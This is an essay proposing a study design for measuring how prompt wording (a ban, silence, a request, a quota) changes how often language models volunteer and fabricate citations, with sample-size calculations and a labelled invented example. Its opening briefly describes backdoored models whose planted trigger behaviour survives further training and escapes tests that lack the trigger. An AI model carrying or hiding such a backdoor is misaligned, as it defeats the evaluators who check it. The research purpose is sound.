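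A language model can have a disposition it has not shown, as a glass can be fragile without being struck. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes evidence that models can keep a backdoor through several kinds of further training. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, so a test without the trigger would not reveal it. More generally, according to the paper, a model's outputs under a sample of conditions are consistent with more than one underlying disposition.

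This point also limits the model view. Saying that a model fabricates because it is disposed to fabricate explains almost nothing, like the claim by a character in a Molière play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Defenders of the model view have to name what produces the behaviour, such as a poor memory for rare works or a trained habit of guessing.

Measuring a model's internal activity could help with this. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the activity inside Tülu 3 8B, an open model, to distinguish fabricated citations from real ones. It scored 0.886 on new questions, where guessing would score 0.5. But the classifier used the activity at the words of each citation, so it cannot be applied to an answer without citations.

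### Requested citations are a poor guide to volunteered ones

A fabrication rate measured when a model must give a set number of citations may not apply to citations it adds without being asked, because a model free to choose may mention only famous works. Niimi found that accuracy rises with a work's citation count, so citations of famous works would be more reliable.

Suppose a model gives a false reference 5% of the time when it tries to cite either of the two best-known papers on a subject, and 60% of the time for any other paper. If it volunteers only the two famous papers, its fabrication rate is 5%. If a prompt requires eight references, the rate becomes:

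(2 × 5% + 6 × 60%) ÷ 8 ≈ 46%

The model's memory is the same in both cases.

Volunteered citations could also be less reliable than requested ones. A model may begin a sentence with "A 2019 study by" because explanations often contain such sentences, and then have to supply a name even if it has not learned one. No published experiment settles which effect is larger.

Naboulsi's data give a rough idea of how much a request changes the reliability of each citation, although many of the questions already called for existing works. Across the twelve models, adding the request hardly changed the share of answers that cited anything (67.7% without it, 66.6% with it). Among answers with citations, the average number of citations rose from about 1.3 to 2.2, and the share with at least one fabricated citation rose from about 49% to 78%.

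Much of that rise could come from the larger number of citations. If each citation in an answer had the same independent chance of being fabricated, that chance would be about 41% without the request and 50% with it. If the citations in an answer were always all real or all fabricated, the chance would be 49% without the request and 78% with it. So the request may have made each citation slightly less reliable or much less reliable. The request also changed which models gave citations.

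### Managing the trigger

Defenders of the request view can accept the argument from dispositions but reply that it matters little in practice. A person with a peanut allergy can stay well by avoiding peanuts, even though they remain allergic. Similarly, on this view, people who want an explanation can avoid fabricated citations by not asking for references, even if the model would have fabricated some when asked.

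This is a good reply if users know the triggers and can avoid them. A person with an allergy relies on accurate labels, but nobody has established which prompts lead models to add references. Users may also be unable to see the standing instructions a company has added to its chatbot. A better test would therefore vary the prompt in small steps to find where models begin to add citations and where they begin to fabricate them.

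### Seven prompts, from a ban to a quota

The test below uses one subject to show the wording. Researchers would repeat it on many subjects.

| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Prohibiting | "Explain how engineers predict fatigue in welded steel. Do not cite any works." |
| Silent | "Explain how engineers predict fatigue in welded steel." |
| Genre | "Write the introduction to a journal article on how engineers predict fatigue in welded steel." |
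| Editing | "Improve the wording of this passage", followed by a passage on the subject with three real citations |
| Optional | The silent prompt, plus "You may cite works if that would help." |
| Request | The silent prompt, plus "Cite your sources." |
| Quota | The silent prompt, plus "Cite exactly eight works." |

Five of the prompts set the same task, so any difference between their results must come from the instruction about citations. Comparing the prohibiting and silent prompts shows how many citations the ban suppresses. Comparing the optional prompt with the request shows whether asking for citations has a different effect from allowing them. The genre prompt tests whether asking for a kind of document that normally has references is enough to produce them.

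For the editing prompt, researchers should compare each edited passage with the original and count only the references that the model added, recording any that it miscopied separately. They should also test the same passage with its citations removed, to find out whether existing citations lead a model to add more.

All the prompts should set the same word limit, since longer answers have more room for citations. Each answer should also come from a new conversation, because an earlier request might still influence a later answer. *Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes testing whether a system's good behaviour is more than compliance by applying sustained pressure, removing it, and observing whether the system returns to its earlier behaviour. To study the influence of earlier requests, researchers could adapt this test by asking for references in several messages and then sending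 the silent prompt. If the model kept adding references, leaving the request out of the final message would not be enough to remove its effect.

Researchers should give every prompt on both well-documented and obscure subjects, sorted in advance by how many works exist on each subject and how often those works are cited. Obscure subjects should still have at least eight real works, so that a model can meet the quota without fabricating any. The literature on them should also predate the models' training data cutoffs, so that researchers don't mistake the effects of recency for those of obscurity. Naboulsi limited the real works to those published before 2023 for this reason, and had to replace 45 court opinions that were too recent.

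### Finding and checking the citations

Researchers should run every answer through two detectors, whatever the prompt. A strict detector would count only full references, and a loose one would also count mentions such as "a 2019 study by Chen". The true citing rate probably lies between the two results. To measure what the detectors miss, researchers could insert known citations of both kinds into a sample of answers and count how many each one finds. They should also read some of the answers in which neither detector found a citation.

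Informal mentions are harder to check, because "a 2019 study by Chen" might refer to any of hundreds of papers. Researchers should label such cases unresolved and report the fabrication rate twice, once without them and once counting them all as fabricated. Naboulsi similarly excluded 355 of 43,200 answers that cited only works the checks could neither confirm nor reject. Counting those answers as fabricated did not change the main conclusions.

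The same program should check all the citations, but even a single checker can change over time. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge 31,980 citations. It labelled 36.9% of the first 16,500 as fabricated, 49.1% of the next 7,500 and 49.8% of the rest, although the kinds of citation hardly changed. If Naboulsi had checked the answers to one prompt first and those to another later, the change in the checker could have looked like an effect of the prompt. Researchers should therefore mix the citations from all the prompts in random order and hide from the checker which prompt produced each one.

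Researchers should also compare the checking program's labels with human judgments on a sample that contains many fabricated citations. In Naboulsi's first check, the program matched the human labels on 96% of 50 citations, but a program that labeled every citation real would have matched 88%.

Researchers should publish the complete prompts, including any system prompt, and state whether the model could search the web. A product's hidden system prompt might include a request for sources even when the user's message does not. A search tool can also add links without the model recalling anything. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that systems with search fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. Researchers should therefore give the model no outside sources in the main test and test search separately.

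### How many answers the test needs

By the rule of three, ruling out a citing rate above *r* with 95% confidence takes at least about 3 ÷ *r* independent answers, none of which contains a citation. For a rate of 1%, that is about 300 answers from each model under each prompt. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

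If the detector finds only 80% of the answers that contain a citation, the number rises:

3 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = 375 answers

Statisticians allow for similar answers on the same subject by treating each subject as a cluster:

effective number of answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per subject − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if answers on the same subject are no more alike than answers on different subjects, and 1 if either all or none of the answers on each subject include citations. With three answers per subject and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2. The test would then need 750 answers on 250 subjects to match 375 answers on 375 subjects. If the main constraint is how many answers can be produced, it is better to add new subjects than to repeat old ones.

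Collecting 375 answers for each combination of seven prompts and two kinds of subject would produce 5,250 answers per model. Testing eight models would require 42,000 answers, slightly fewer than the 43,200 that Naboulsi collected from twelve.

Clustering matters for the fabrication rate too, because citations on the same subject tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao, Tang and Qian accounted for this with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 144 questions at random from their 144, allowing repeats, kept all the citations for each question together, and recalculated the rate. They did this 1,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For Claude Sonnet's baseline answers, 38.1% of citations existed, with a range of 33.5% to 42.6%. Treating the 720 citations as independent would have given a narrower range, about 35% to 42%. About 440 independent citations would give the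 wider range.

It takes many more answers to measure how often a model fabricates the citations it volunteers than to rule out a high citing rate. If a model volunteered 20 citations and all were real, its fabrication rate could still be as high as 14%. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 independent citations. If 5% of answers cite anything and each of those contains two citations, the test needs at least 1,000 answers to a prompt that doesn't mention citations.

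### An invented example

The figures below are invented to show how to read the results. They describe one model that gave 400 answers to each prompt on each kind of subject, and they omit three of the seven prompts.

| Prompt | Subjects | Answers that cite | Citations | Fabricated | Citing rate | Fabrication rate | Fabricated per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibiting | Both | 0 of 800 | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |
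| Silent | Well documented | 40 of 400 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Silent | Obscure | 10 of 400 | 20 | 8 | 2.5% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Request | Well documented | 400 of 400 | 1,600 | 160 | 100% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Request | Obscure | 400 of 400 | 1,600 | 640 | 100% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Quota of eight | Well documented | 400 of 400 | 3,200 | 640 | 100% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Quota of eight | Obscure | 400 of 400 | 3,200 | 1,920 | 100% | 60% | 4.8 |

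The last column is the product of the citing rate, the number of citations in each answer that cites, and the fabrication rate. For well-documented subjects:

silent prompt: 10% × 2 × 10% = 0.02

request: 100% × 4 × 10% = 0.4

The request for citations makes fabricated ones twenty times as common, but only because it increases the total number of citations, and the fabrication rate stays the same. The quota increases the total further and doubles the fabrication rate.

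The fabrication rate for each kind of subject is the same with and without a request, but combining the two kinds would hide this. Under the silent prompt, 16 of the 100 citations are fabricated (16%), compared with 800 of the 3,200 under the request (25%). The combined rate is higher under the request because only half of the requested citations concern well-documented subjects, compared with 80% of the volunteered ones.

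The same problem can arise within a single subject if, without a request, the model cites only the works it can recall most reliably. Because the prompt affects which answers contain citations, the fabrication rates with and without a request are based on different sets of answers and works. Counting fabricated citations per answer avoids this problem because it includes every answer. To compare reliability more fairly, researchers could take each answer in which the model gave two citations without being asked, put the same question in a new conversation, and ask for exactly two.

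Even then, the test would have too few answers to show that a request leaves reliability unchanged on obscure subjects. The 40% rate for obscure subjects under the silent prompt comes from 8 fabricated citations out of 20. If the citations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 64%.

### What the possible results would mean

A real test could produce several of these results at once, and different models could produce different ones.

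| Result | Request view | Model view | Joint view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citations under the silent, genre and editing prompts, but fabricated ones on request | Holds for these models and prompts, apart from citing rates too low for the sample to rule out | Survives as a claim about dispositions | Compatible |
| Models volunteer citations, and all are real | Holds for fabrication, although models do cite unasked, if the sample of citations is large | Survives if models volunteer only works they know well | Compatible |
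| Models fabricate citations under the silent prompt | False as a general claim | Supported | Compatible if the prompt also affects the rate |
| Models fabricate under the genre or editing prompt but not the silent one | Survives only if these prompts count as requests | Survives, but has to explain why these prompts matter | Supported if the effect differs between models in ways that do not simply add up |
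| Volunteered and requested citations are equally reliable when the question and number match | A request adds citations without making each one less reliable | Supported | Weakened as an account of the fabrication rate |
| The fabrication rate rises under the quota but not under a plain request | The required number, and not the request itself, makes citations less reliable | Supported if the extra references are to less familiar works | Supported if the size of the rise depends on the model |
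| The same change of prompt raises the fabrication rate in some models and lowers it in others | Cannot explain the result alone | Can explain it only through differences in what the models learned | Supported |
| All models have similar fabrication rates under each prompt, but the rates differ widely between prompts that call for the same works | Supported as an account of what changes the rate | Weakened | Weakened, because the prompt's effect can be separated from the model's |
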